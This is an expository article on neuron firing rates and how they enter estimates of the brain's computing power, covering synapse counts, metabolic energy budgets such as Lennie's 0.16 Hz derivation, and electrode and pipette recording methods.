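# Average firing rates and sparse activity in estimates of the brain's computing power

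## How a firing rate becomes an estimate of operations per second

Estimates of the human brain's computing power give the number of arithmetic operations per second that a computer might have to perform to match what the brain does. Nobody can measure this number directly. The most common method multiplies the number of connections between nerve cells by the average number of signals that arrive at a connection each second, and then by the number of arithmetic operations a computer would need to process one signal. The connections are hard to count, but most estimates of their number fall within a factor of ten. The values used for the average signalling rate vary far more, from about 0.1 to 200 per second, and the total is directly proportional to this rate.

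### Neurons, spikes and synapses

Neurons are cells specialised for sending and receiving electrical and chemical signals. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a long report for the funder then named Open Philanthropy, gives the textbook account of how they do this. A neuron collects signals from other neurons through branching extensions called dendrites, and sends signals away from the cell body along a long fibre called the axon. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and chloride ions different inside and outside, which creates a voltage across the membrane. When this voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike or action potential, travels down the axon to its many endings. Each ending meets another cell, usually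 at a dendrite, across a narrow gap, and this meeting point is called a synapse. There the spike can trigger the release of a neurotransmitter, a chemical that crosses the gap and raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage. Modellers often summarise the expected size of this change in a single number, the synaptic weight.

A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it sends per second, in hertz (Hz), averaged over a stated period. The population mean rate is the total number of spikes in a population of neurons, divided by the number of neurons, including silent ones, and by the length of the period in seconds. A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse, so a neuron with 5,000 outgoing synapses causes 5,000 synaptic events each time it fires. An arrival counts even if the synapse releases no neurotransmitter, which is often the case. The chance that a spike triggers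 release at a single release site ranges from below 10% in some axon endings to above 90% in others.

The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. The figure comes from a 2009 study that, as Goriely (2024) points out in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, covered only four brains, all from men between 50 and 71. Such a small sample shows only that the average lies somewhere between 73 and 99 billion. A second group used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, with a range of 61 to 73 billion for the true mean. Nobody has explained the difference. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the familiar number but advises caution in using it. The disagreement matters little for estimates of computing power, since 61 and 99 billion differ by a factor of only 1.6. The location of the neurons matters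 more, because an average over all neurons is mostly an average over the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. In the literature that Nowinski (2024) reviews in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, most studies put 10 to 20 billion neurons in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and the most credible counts put 50 to 70 billion in the cerebellum.

Synapses are harder to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and decay soon after death. The best direct figures cover the neocortex, which makes up most of the cerebral cortex. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) gives an average of 164 trillion for five young men, and *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003) gives about 150 trillion. For the whole brain, Carlsmith found that most estimates are between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses per neuron, or 1e14 to 1e15 synapses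 (100 trillion to 1,000 trillion).

Multiplying a per-neuron figure by the brain's 86 billion neurons can give a wrong total if the figure describes only one region. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain*, a page by a research group that studies the future of AI, notes that the commonly used value of 7,000 synapses per neuron applies to the neocortex. Multiplying it by the roughly 20 billion neocortical neurons gives 1.4e14 synapses, close to the direct counts. Multiplying it by every neuron in the brain gives 6e14, and no measurement supports the extra synapses. A smaller error can come from counting each synapse twice, because it joins two neurons. Nowinski halves the product of neurons and synapses per neuron to avoid this, which is correct only if "synapses per neuron" includes both incoming and outgoing synapses.

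### The formula

A FLOP is one floating-point operation: an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in a format akin to scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. With these terms the standard estimate is

operations per second = number of synapses × population mean rate × FLOPs per synaptic event.

Multiplying 1e14 synapses by a population mean rate of 1 Hz and 1 FLOP per synaptic event gives 1e14 FLOP/s. The estimate is 1e15 FLOP/s at 10 Hz and 1e13 FLOP/s at 0.1 Hz.

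The first two factors together give the number of synaptic events per second, which is meaningful even without counting arithmetic operations. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* treats it as a measure of communication. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second, a unit for how fast a computer passes messages along the links of a network, and the brain's links are its synapses. On this reading, the count is a lower bound on the communication a computer would need to simulate the brain down to its connections and spikes.

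The third factor, the number of FLOPs per spike arriving at a synapse, is a modelling choice. Carlsmith argues for a value of 1 because an arriving spike changes the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that corresponds to the synaptic weight, which a computer can represent with one addition. Some authors would add a multiplication, by analogy with artificial neural networks, where each input is multiplied by a weight before the results are summed. But a spike either arrives or does not, so the multiplication would always be by 1 or 0. The inputs in an artificial network resemble firing rates, and a real neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate, so even the analogy gives fewer than two FLOPs per spike.

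One reason to assume more FLOPs per spike is that the channels that open at a synapse close over some milliseconds, and the shape of that rise and decay can affect when the receiving neuron fires. Rahul Sarpeshkar, whom Carlsmith discusses, counts 40 FLOPs per spike for this effect alone. Carlsmith's shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), uses 1 to 100 FLOPs per event. With 1e14 to 1e15 synapses and Carlsmith's preferred rate of 0.1 to 1 Hz, there are 1e13 to 1e15 events per second, so the estimate becomes 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

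The formula leaves out the computation needed to model how each neuron combines its inputs and fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which for roughly 1e11 neurons comes to 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s again. At the high end, modelling the neurons could therefore take as much computation as modelling the synapses, and a lower firing rate would not necessarily reduce the computation for the neurons. He treats learning as a further source of uncertainty, though he thinks various models of it fit within the same range.

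*The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) estimates a fruit fly brain's computation at 1e9 FLOP/s, assuming 1,000 input synapses per neuron and a mean firing rate of 10 Hz. A fly has over 100,000 neurons, and 1e5 neurons × 1e3 synapses × 10 Hz is 1e9 synaptic events per second, so the estimate amounts to about one FLOP per event. According to the paper, this ignores all computation inside the neurons, and neurons simple enough to justify the calculation are almost certainly too simple to be realistic.

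### Why the rate has to be an average over all neurons

To calculate the number of synaptic events per second, multiply each neuron's firing rate by its number of outgoing synapses and add the results. If all neurons have the same number of outgoing synapses, this sum equals the total number of synapses times the arithmetic mean of the firing rates. The average must be the arithmetic mean because only that mean, multiplied by the number of neurons, gives the total number of spikes per second.

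Suppose ten neurons have 1,000 outgoing synapses each. Nine fire at 0.1 Hz and one fires at 10 Hz, so together they produce 10,900 synaptic events per second. Multiplying the 10,000 synapses by the mean rate of 1.09 Hz gives the same total. The median rate of 0.1 Hz gives only 1,000 events per second, too low by a factor of about eleven, because it describes the typical neuron well but typical neurons produce few of the events in this group. The busiest neuron's rate gives 100,000, too high by a factor of about nine.

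The firing rate of a neuron responding to a stimulus can also be much higher than the population average. An experimenter might show an animal a picture and find a neuron that fires at 20 Hz, but that is the rate of one neuron while the picture is visible. If one neuron in twenty responds this way and the rest stay almost silent, the population mean is about 1 Hz.

Even the plain mean is an approximation when neurons differ in how many synapses they have. The formula underestimates the total if busy neurons have more outgoing synapses than quiet ones, and overestimates it if they have fewer. An exact total would require weighting each neuron's firing rate by its number of outgoing synapses, and nobody has the data to do this for a whole human brain.

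Estimates go most wrong when they use neurons' maximum firing rate, and some published papers still do. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) takes its rate from the absolute refractory period, the short interval after a spike in which a neuron cannot fire again. One divided by that interval is 1,000 to 2,000 Hz, and the paper's result for the human brain is 8.6e16 to 1.72e18 FLOP/s. This assumes that all 86 billion neurons fire constantly at their maximum rate and that each spike takes 1,000 to 10,000 operations. With a rate of 1 Hz, the result would be 8.6e13 to 8.6e14 FLOP/s. *Quantifying Resource Use in Computations* (2009) uses bytes instead of FLOPs and a maximum rate of about 500 Hz. It multiplies the 6e15 bytes needed to describe the state of all synapses by 500 to get 3e18 bytes per second. The paper presents this as a conservative estimate, which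 is hard to accept because the brain's energy supply could not come near to sustaining that rate across all neurons.

The maximum firing rate is useful for estimating what the tissue could do if every neuron fired as fast as possible. Someone sizing a machine for the brain's busiest moments would still use an average across all neurons, taking its highest value over some short window.

### What the total stands for

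Carlsmith explains what such a number can show by analogy with someone who wants to build a brick bridge over a river and has one old bridge to learn from. If the old bridge is brick, counting its bricks shows that, say, 100,000 are enough, but not how few would do. If it is steel, the question of how many bricks are "equivalent" to it has no clear answer until the questioner says what the two bridges must have in common.

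A FLOP/s estimate is an amount of processing power that may be enough for a computer to match the brain's performance on cognitive tasks. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, and puts the chance that a computer would need more than 1e21 FLOP/s below 10%, though he acknowledges that these judgments are very uncertain. They also assume that someone finds the right software, which may be very hard, and that the computer has enough memory and moves data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), memory capacity and the speed of connections between processors now limit simulations of mammal-sized brains more than raw processing power does.

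The minimum could be well below the budget. Evolution had to build the brain out of cells, within limits on volume, energy and growth, and could not redesign it from scratch, so there may be more efficient ways to do the same tasks. Paul Christiano, whom Carlsmith consulted, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If he is right, the minimum is closer to the budget for a machine that must do everything a person can. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

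The computing power "equivalent" to a brain depends on what the computer has to reproduce. Emulating a brain is much more demanding than matching its task performance, because under the definition Zanichelli and colleagues use, an emulation must reproduce the brain's internal chain of causes at some chosen level of detail, as well as its outputs. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 estimates of 1e18, 1e22 and 1e25 FLOP/s for three levels of detail. None of these contradicts an estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s for task performance. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which measures the computing capacity of civilisations in brains, uses 1e16 FLOP/s per brain, chosen from a range of 1e15 to 1e17. It calls this a reference unit and does not claim that a computer of that speed would reproduce a mind. If the word "equivalent" has to be used, this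 seems the right way to use it.

### Why people want the number

Much of the interest in these estimates comes from comparing computers with brains. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil used them to forecast when available hardware would match the brain, and Open Philanthropy wanted Carlsmith's analysis for its own work on when AI systems will be able to do what people do. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) projects how many AI systems with person-like traits the world's chips could run, which requires some estimate of the computing capacity needed per individual. *More than MACs* (2025) compares energy efficiency. Using a mean rate of 0.7 Hz, 1e14 to 1e15 synapses and a power of 20 watts, it estimates that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per second per watt. Most of the 170 AI chips in the survey it cites fall below the lower figure. A mean rate of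 7 Hz would have made the brain's estimated efficiency ten times higher. Researchers also multiply the brain's FLOP/s by the seconds a person spends growing up to get a rough figure for the computation behind one human education. They compare this with the computation used to train AI systems to judge how much better learning algorithms could become.

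## Firing rates inferred from the brain's energy supply

No experimenter can record from every neuron in a brain at once, but the fuel that a piece of living brain consumes supplies all of them, including those that almost never fire. Every spike uses some of this energy, so the supply limits how many spikes the tissue can produce. Researchers estimate the energy available for spikes each second, divide it by the cost of one spike, and divide again by the number of neurons:

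population mean rate = energy available for spikes per second ÷ (energy per spike × number of neurons).

The usual unit in these calculations is a molecule of ATP (adenosine triphosphate). Cells make ATP mainly by oxidising glucose, and break it down wherever they need energy. An energy budget for the brain is therefore largely a count of how many ATP molecules the tissue makes and how many each process uses.

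### The cost of a spike in rodents

Most later energy budgets are based on the one for rodents in Attwell and Laughlin's *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001). Grey matter is the tissue that contains the neurons' cell bodies and most of their synapses. Attwell and Laughlin calculated how much energy a spike uses by counting ions. When a neuron fires, sodium ions flow in, and a pump in the membrane removes them, using one ATP molecule for every three ions.

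The average rodent axon runs for about 4 centimetres through the grey matter. The estimate starts with the smallest number of sodium ions that could produce the voltage jump along the whole axon, calculated from its length and thickness, and adds the ions needed for the cell body and dendrites. It then multiplies the sum by four, because potassium already flows out of the cell while sodium is still flowing in, and extra sodium has to enter to make up for it. The result is 3.8e8 ATP molecules for the spike itself.

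The spike then arrives at about 8,000 synapses. Attwell and Laughlin assumed that a quarter of them release a vesicle, a small packet of neurotransmitter. Each release uses about 1.6e5 ATP, most of it for pumping out the ions that enter the receiving neuron. The synapses add 3.3e8 ATP, bringing the total to 7.1e8 ATP per spike. A neuron also uses energy when it isn't firing, because ions leak through its membrane and the pump has to keep working to maintain the resting potential, the voltage of an inactive cell. This takes 4.4e8 ATP per second for one neuron and one glial cell, a type of supporting cell.

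Attwell and Laughlin assumed a firing rate rather than trying to derive one from these energy requirements, which alone do not determine it. They used 4 Hz, the top of a range of averages from recordings in freely moving rats. They calculated that a cortex firing at that rate would use 30 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute for signalling, and added 10 for housekeeping, the upkeep that cells need whether or not they signal. The total of 40 is in the middle of the 33 to 50 that other researchers had measured in rats. At 4 Hz, spikes account for 47% of the signalling energy, the currents in receiving neurons for 34% and resting potentials for 13%.

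The agreement supports a rate of several hertz in rats but does not establish 4 Hz specifically. Each additional spike per neuron per second uses 6.5 micromoles in this budget, so the measured range is compatible with any rate from about 3 to 5.5 Hz, even if all the budget's energy figures are exactly right.

### Lennie's derivation for the human neocortex

Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, started from the energy supply and calculated the average firing rate it could support. He assumed that human neurons work like rat neurons but are larger, so he scaled up Attwell and Laughlin's estimates of energy use.

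He started from scans of people at rest, which show that the cortex consumes about 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute. One glucose molecule yields about 30 ATP. With a surface of 190,000 square millimetres and a thickness of 2.5 millimetres, the neocortex weighs about 475 grams, so it uses 3.4e21 ATP molecules per minute.

Only part of this energy goes to moving ions. Blocking the sodium-potassium pump with the drug ouabain cuts the tissue's energy consumption by about half. Lennie therefore assigned 1.7e21 ATP per minute to the pump and the rest mainly to housekeeping. The pump uses some of its share to maintain resting potentials. Lennie estimated that this takes 8.6e8 ATP per second for a human neuron, which has more membrane than a rat neuron and so leaks more, and 3.1e8 for a glial cell. For the whole neocortex, this comes to 1.3e21 ATP per minute, which leaves 3.9e20 for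 the ion flows that spikes cause.

Lennie estimates that the average human neocortical neuron has 17,500 synapses and 100 millimetres of axon within the grey matter. If half the synapses fail to release a vesicle, the currents that one spike sets off in receiving neurons use 1.2e9 ATP molecules. Sending the spike through the axon, cell body and dendrites uses 9.2e8, and releasing and recycling neurotransmitter uses another 2.1e8. He gives the total as 2.4e9, 3.3 times as much as in a rat. Pumping sodium and potassium accounts for 2.2e9 of this total.

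The remaining 3.9e20 ATP per minute is 6.5e18 per second, or 3.4e8 per second for each of the 1.9e10 neurons in the neocortex. At 2.2e9 ATP per spike, this supports 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, or about one spike every six seconds.

Lennie gives the energy used per spike as 2.4e9 but divides by 2.2e9. The smaller number is correct here because he is dividing only the energy the pump has left, which should not have to cover recycling neurotransmitter. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015), which checks the derivation, considers the use of 2.2e9 a small error.

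Lennie also tried a set of assumptions that all raise the estimated rate. In this set, three quarters of synapses fail, a quarter of the axons have an insulating myelin sheath that reduces the energy each spike uses, and axons and dendrites are 25% thicker. Glucose consumption rises to 0.50 micromoles per gram per minute and the pump's share to 60%. With all five changes, the estimated rate is 0.94 Hz.

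He then calculated that the neocortex alone would use more energy than the whole brain normally does if its rate exceeded 1.8 Hz on his best estimates, or 3.1 Hz on the lenient ones. At 13 Hz the neocortex would use more energy than the whole body. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) repeats 3.1 Hz as a limit on firing and notes that it is probably optimistic. That seems right, since a neocortex firing at that rate would leave no energy for the rest of the brain.

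### A small difference between two large numbers

Subtracting 1.3e21 from 1.7e21 gives the energy left for spikes, which is only about 11% of what the neocortex consumes. A modest error in either number therefore causes a much larger percentage error in the remainder. Published values for the pump's share of energy range from 40% to 60%. At 40% the estimated firing rate falls to 0.02 Hz, and at 60% it rises to 0.30 Hz, a fifteenfold difference. If the pump's share were 38%, no energy would be left for spikes.

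An increase of about 30% in the energy needed to maintain resting potentials would also reduce the rate to zero. Lennie admits that his estimate of this energy is less certain than his others. It depends on the membrane's electrical resistance, and he assumed a higher resistance than most experiments have found. If those experiments are right, neurons leak more current than he assumed and the rate is even lower than 0.16 Hz.

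His supplement varies the other assumptions one at a time:

| Assumption | Value in the main estimate | Alternative | Resulting mean rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump's share of energy use | 50% | 40% | 0.02 Hz |
| | | 60% | 0.30 Hz |
| Glucose use, micromoles per gram per minute | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.51 Hz |
| Synapses that fail to release | 50% | 20% | 0.12 Hz |
| | | 80% | 0.24 Hz |
| Neurons per cubic millimetre | 40,000 | 20,000 | 0.23 Hz |
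| Thickness of axons and dendrites | as in rodents | 25% thicker, same total volume | 0.26 Hz |
| Myelin on axons within the cortex | none | all axons | 0.18 Hz |

Thicker fibres raise the rate because they must be shorter to fill the same volume, and so have less membrane in total. Glucose consumption has the largest effect in absolute terms. Raising it by half triples the rate, because resting potentials use the same amount of energy as before and half of the additional energy goes to spikes.

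Lennie concludes that no single uncertainty has a large effect on the rate. This is fair for his purpose, which was to show that only a small fraction of cortical neurons can be strongly active at once, because every value in the table is well below 1 Hz. But the lowest and highest values differ by a factor of 25, which matters more for an estimate of operations per second.

The scaling from rat to human is a separate source of doubt, and AI Impacts has little confidence in it. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that a human neuron needs 2.6 times as much energy at rest as a rat neuron. If both needed the same amount, Lennie's calculation would give about 0.5 Hz.

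Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, compared six species of rodents and primates, including humans, and found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40%. It also did not depend on how densely the neurons were packed, which is a rough indicator of their size. Lennie's figures fit this pattern fairly well, implying 3.0e9 ATP per second for each human neocortical neuron, against about 4.4e9 for a rat neuron in Attwell and Laughlin's budget. If human neurons receive no more energy than rat neurons but need far more for each spike, they must fire much less often. But the data would also fit if human neurons needed about as much energy as rat neurons to fire at the same rate, in which case Lennie overestimated their energy needs and underestimated their firing rate. Measurements of total consumption are not enough to distinguish these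 explanations.

AI Impacts gives an upper limit of about 1.3 Hz. Even if nearly all the energy went to signalling, Lennie's estimate of the firing rate would be too low by only a factor of 8. This limit does not depend on the subtraction, so it avoids the uncertainty about the pump and the resting potentials, but it still relies on Lennie's figure for the energy used per spike.

### Why more synapses mean fewer spikes

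Estimates of the brain's computing power usually treat the number of synapses and the firing rate as separate unknowns, and their highest total comes from multiplying the highest value of each. But the brain's energy supply limits how high both can be at once, because synaptic currents account for about half the energy a spike uses. If each neuron has more synapses, each spike uses more energy, and the same supply supports fewer spikes.

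Let E be the energy available for spikes per second, N the number of neurons and s the number of synapses per neuron. Let a be the cost of sending a spike through its own neuron, and b the average cost of one synaptic event. Then

mean rate = E ÷ (N × (a + b × s)).

Multiplying this by the total number of synapses, N × s, gives the number of synaptic events per second:

events per second = E × s ÷ (a + b × s).

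In Lennie's figures, a is about 1e9 ATP. The currents caused by releasing a vesicle at a synapse use 1.4e5 ATP, but half of the synapses do not release one, so b is about 7e4 ATP. As s grows, the number of events per second approaches E ÷ b but cannot exceed it. Lennie's estimate leaves 6.5e18 ATP per second for spikes, which limits the neocortex to about 9e13 events per second, however many synapses it has.

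Lennie's estimate uses a synapse density that implies 330 trillion synapses in the neocortex, about twice the direct counts of 150 to 164 trillion. With 164 trillion synapses, each spike uses less energy, so the estimated firing rate rises from 0.16 to about 0.22 Hz. Halving the number of synapses therefore reduces synaptic events by only about a third, from 5.3e13 to 3.6e13 per second.

The top of the usual range for synaptic events in the whole brain seems to require a large share of the brain's energy. Carlsmith's range ends at 1e15 events per second, based on 1e15 synapses and a rate of 1 Hz. At 7e4 ATP each, these events would use 7e19 ATP per second, more than half of the roughly 1.3e20 available to the whole brain by Lennie's figures. The brain would also need energy to send spikes, maintain resting potentials and carry out housekeeping. At 10 Hz, the same number of synapses would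 need more than five times the brain's entire supply for synaptic currents alone. Both totals would be lower if most synapses failed to release transmitter, since an event without release uses very little energy.

The brain's operations per second can be estimated from its energy supply without estimating a firing rate. *Energetics of the brain and AI* describes one such calculation, made by Ralph Merkle in 1989. In axons with myelin, a spike jumps between gaps in the sheath called nodes of Ranvier, and Merkle estimated that each jump uses 5e-15 joules. With 10 watts of usable power, the brain could produce 2e15 jumps per second. He took this to be about equal to the number of synaptic operations, and settled on a range of 1e13 to 1e16 operations per second. Dividing the brain's whole ATP supply by Lennie's figure for the ATP used per synaptic event gives a similar maximum of 1.8e15 events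 per second. Both 2e15 and 1.8e15 are upper limits rather than estimates of what the brain does, because they assign all the energy to a single process.

The energy used per event may differ between regions, however. In *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains*, Karbowski (2012) divided the energy use of brain tissue by its density of synapses at different ages. Within a species and brain region, energy use per synapse barely changed from birth to adulthood, even though the number of synapses rose and fell considerably. He then used a model of brain metabolism to derive firing rates from energy use, and found that synapses were generally weaker where neurons fired faster. If so, synaptic events use less energy in regions with high firing rates, and neurons there can fire faster than they could if the energy per event were fixed.

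Karbowski estimates 1.6e5 to 2.8e5 ATP per second per synapse for primate cortex, and Lennie's figures give 1.7e5. At 7e4 ATP per event, the cortex could average at most about 2 to 4 Hz, even if it used all its energy for synaptic currents.

### What later budgets change

The largest correction since 2003 has been to the energy used by spikes. Attwell and Laughlin used a factor of four to account for the overlap of sodium and potassium flows, based on the giant axon of the squid. In 2009 two groups, Alle and colleagues and Carter and Bean, measured much less overlap in mammalian neurons. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, therefore replaced the factor of 4 with 1.24 for the cerebral cortex. This reduced the estimated energy used by spikes by 69% and the total for signalling from 30 to 20.4 micromoles of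 ATP per gram per minute. Spikes' share of signalling energy fell from 47% to 21%, and the share for currents in receiving neurons rose from 34% to 50%.

Howarth and colleagues kept the assumed rate of 4 Hz, so their energy budget isn't evidence for that rate. If housekeeping uses 25% to 50% of the total, they predict that the rat's cortex consumes 27 to 41 micromoles per gram per minute, compared with the measured 33 to 50. The lower estimate of the energy used per spike leaves some of the measured consumption unexplained. They attribute this gap mainly to uncertainty about housekeeping, but a higher firing rate would also close it.

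Lennie adopted the factor of four with the rest of the rat energy budget. Replacing it with 1.24 in his calculation raises the estimated human firing rate from 0.16 to about 0.23 Hz. The effect is limited because synaptic currents were the largest part of the energy per spike in his estimate. Even if sending a spike took no energy, the rate would only be 0.28 Hz.

Other evidence points to a lower rate. The review *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* argues that Lennie, like Attwell and Laughlin, assumed too low a probability of neurotransmitter release and so underestimated the energy synapses use. *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex* also describes human cortical synapses as releasing with high probability. If only 20% of synapses fail to release and spikes use the lower amount of energy given in the 2012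 budget, the two corrections nearly cancel out, and Lennie's calculation gives 0.15 Hz, almost exactly his original result.

According to *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, earlier energy budgets may also have underestimated the energy used to recycle vesicles, because synapses quickly lose the ability to retrieve them when ATP production stops. This matters less for the inferred firing rate, because release and recycling together make up only 9% of Lennie's estimate of the energy used per spike.

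The number of synapses that release neurotransmitter after a spike could matter much more. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, asked how many synapses a neuron should have to process the most information per unit of energy. In their model, efficiency is highest when a neuron's number of input synapses multiplied by their success rate is about 2,000, which is close to the value they derive from data. Lennie's corresponding number is 8,750, since half of his 17,500 synapses succeed. With 2,000 successful synapses and the lower energy use per spike, his method would give a firing rate of about 0.6 Hz.

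Levy and Calvert were studying the efficiency of computation, and their energy budget is not an independent estimate of the mean firing rate. It divides energy between computation and communication instead of between spikes and synapses. This division is sensitive to the details, since their earlier version, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), estimated that communication uses only a little over 20 times as much energy as computation.

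*Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026), a paper that simulates a network of spiking neurons, reports a new figure for the brain's energy supply. The brain could obtain 17 watts from its glucose, but some of the glucose remains unoxidised and 8.89 watts becomes heat, which leaves 6.19 watts as ATP. The cortical grey matter receives 3.09 watts of this.

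Comparing this with Lennie's supply requires a figure for the energy in a molecule of ATP. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) uses 0.4 electronvolts, or 6.4e-20 joules, which makes Lennie's supply about 3.6 watts. The same paper estimates 4.4 watts for the human cortex, which is 46% of the brain's total and close to Lennie's 44%. The highest of the three figures for the cortex is only 1.4 times the lowest, but with Lennie's other assumptions unchanged, 3.09 watts would support an average firing rate of about 0.05 Hz and 4.4 watts would support about 0.3 Hz.

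The most important disagreement is about how much of the brain's energy goes to spikes. In Lennie's budget the share is 13%, including the synaptic activity that spikes cause. *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's spontaneous activity, reports that several approaches put the share at 60% to 80%, though it advises caution about the basis for this estimate. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* summarises work on rats and humans by Hyder and colleagues, who found that signalling uses about four times as much energy as everything else, or about 80% of the total. They found the same ratio in both species and at different levels of activity.

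Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, estimated that only about half of the brain's energy use directly serves information processing. They blocked one housekeeping process after another in slices of juvenile rat brain and measured how much oxygen consumption fell. Two parts of the cell's internal skeleton accounted for 25% and 22% of oxygen consumption, and lipid synthesis for 18%. Slices of young tissue may not represent an adult human cortex, but the experiment shows that housekeeping can use a substantial share of the brain's energy.

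A share of 60% to 80% would change the result more than any correction to the energy used per spike. With Lennie's figures for energy supply and energy per spike, it would support rates of 0.75 to 1.0 Hz. The lower energy per spike would raise this to between 1.0 and 1.4 Hz, and Levy and Calvert's 2,000 successful synapses would raise it further, to 3 to 4 Hz. This last range uses the value of each quantity that gives the highest rate, as Lennie's lenient case did, so it should count as an upper limit. Such results are also hard to check against observation in people. An index of wakefulness computed from EEG, the electrical activity at the scalp, can show whether cortical activity rises and falls with energy use, but it cannot be used to count spikes.

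Researchers still use 4 Hz as a standard value. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* combines the 3.09 watts supplied to human cortical grey matter with a division of energy that assumes an average firing rate of 4 Hz. About 40% goes to housekeeping and resting potentials, 16% to spikes and 44% to synapses. The 4 Hz rate came from rats. With Lennie's figures for synapses and the lower energy estimate for spikes, firing at 4 Hz in the human neocortex would take about 8.6 watts, more than the 6.19 watts of ATP available to the whole brain. Even with only 2,000 successful synapses per spike, it would take about 3 watts, nearly all the power the cortical grey matter receives.

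## Firing rates measured by recording from neurons

Recordings count spikes directly, unlike energy budgets, but only in a sample of neurons. The sample's average firing rate matches the population's only if the method detects neurons that rarely fire as readily as active ones, and no common method fully does. Metal and silicon electrodes over-represent active neurons, and optical methods miss many isolated spikes. Glass pipettes give the most representative samples but record only one cell at a time. Reported mean rates in animal cortex range from below 0.1 Hz to 18 Hz, and much of that spread comes from differences in method, cortical layer and animal.

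### Extracellular electrodes

An extracellular electrode is a thin wire or silicon probe with a contact that sits between neurons. Each spike briefly changes the voltage in the fluid around the cell, and the change shrinks with distance. In *How many neurons can we see with current spike sorting algorithms?*, Pedreira, Martinez and colleagues (2012) describe three zones around the contact. Within about 50 micrometres, spikes are large enough for researchers to assign them to individual neurons. Between 50 and 140 micrometres, spikes stand out from the noise but look too alike to sort by neuron. Beyond 140 micrometres, they only add to the noise.

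Because one contact picks up spikes from several neurons, researchers use software to group the spikes by size and shape. This is called spike sorting, and each group, or unit, should correspond to one neuron. According to *Optimal Localist and Distributed Coding of Spatiotemporal Spike Patterns*, sorting algorithms need tens of spikes from a neuron to identify it. Thirty spikes in a ten-minute recording is a rate of 0.05 Hz, so neurons that fire much more slowly than that don't form a unit.

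Experimenters add to the bias because they often move an electrode until it picks up a cell that responds well, and they look for stimuli that make it respond strongly. The same paper concludes that mean firing rates across time and cells are largely unknown and could be below 1 Hz.

Measured firing rates also depend on the depth of the electrode, because rates differ between the cortex's six layers. *Neural coding in barrel cortex during whisker-guided locomotion* used silicon probes with 32 contacts in 13 running mice. Most of the units came from the deep layers, where rates were also higher, so a plain average over those units would give the more active layers too much weight.

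AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* collects several averages from visual areas. Neurons in the primary visual cortex of anaesthetised cats fired at about 4.0 Hz when the cats were shown a video of natural scenes, and at 2.5 Hz during white noise. An earlier study of unanaesthetised cats found 8.9 Hz. In the inferior temporal cortex of awake macaques, an area that helps to recognise objects, the mean was 18 Hz during video and 14 Hz with a blank screen. The recordings from the anaesthetised cats and the macaques included only cells that responded to visual stimuli, so these averages are probably too high for the areas as a whole. AI Impacts divides them by about ten to correct for missed neurons, a step that needs closer examination.

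### Glass pipettes on cells chosen without regard to activity

A glass pipette touching a neuron picks up the spikes of that cell alone, so spike sorting is unnecessary. Researchers lower the pipette into the cortex and watch its electrical resistance, which rises when the tip meets a cell. In cell-attached recording, which is similar to juxtacellular recording, the membrane stays intact. In whole-cell recording, the experimenter breaks through the membrane, which reveals voltage changes too small to trigger a spike but also alters the fluid inside the cell. Because researchers find cells by resistance and not by spikes, with either technique they can sample a neuron that rarely fires as easily as one that fires constantly.

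*Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* (Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador, 2008) reports cell-attached recordings from awake rats. Its main analysis covers 145 neurons from 24 animals. Before each tone, the mean rate was 4.9 Hz and the median 2.8 Hz. During and just after tones, the mean rose to between 5.4 and 7.0 Hz, but the median was only 2.0 to 2.7 Hz, because a tone strongly excited a few neurons and had little effect on most of the others. A few cells fired less than once in 100 seconds.

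Contact with a pipette might have slowed the cells' firing, so Hromádka and colleagues measured the shortest gap between two spikes in each neuron. The median was 4 milliseconds, which shows that most cells could fire rapidly when something drove them. Their sample leaves out completely silent cells because they accepted a cell only after it had fired at least once, to be sure it was a neuron and not a glial cell.

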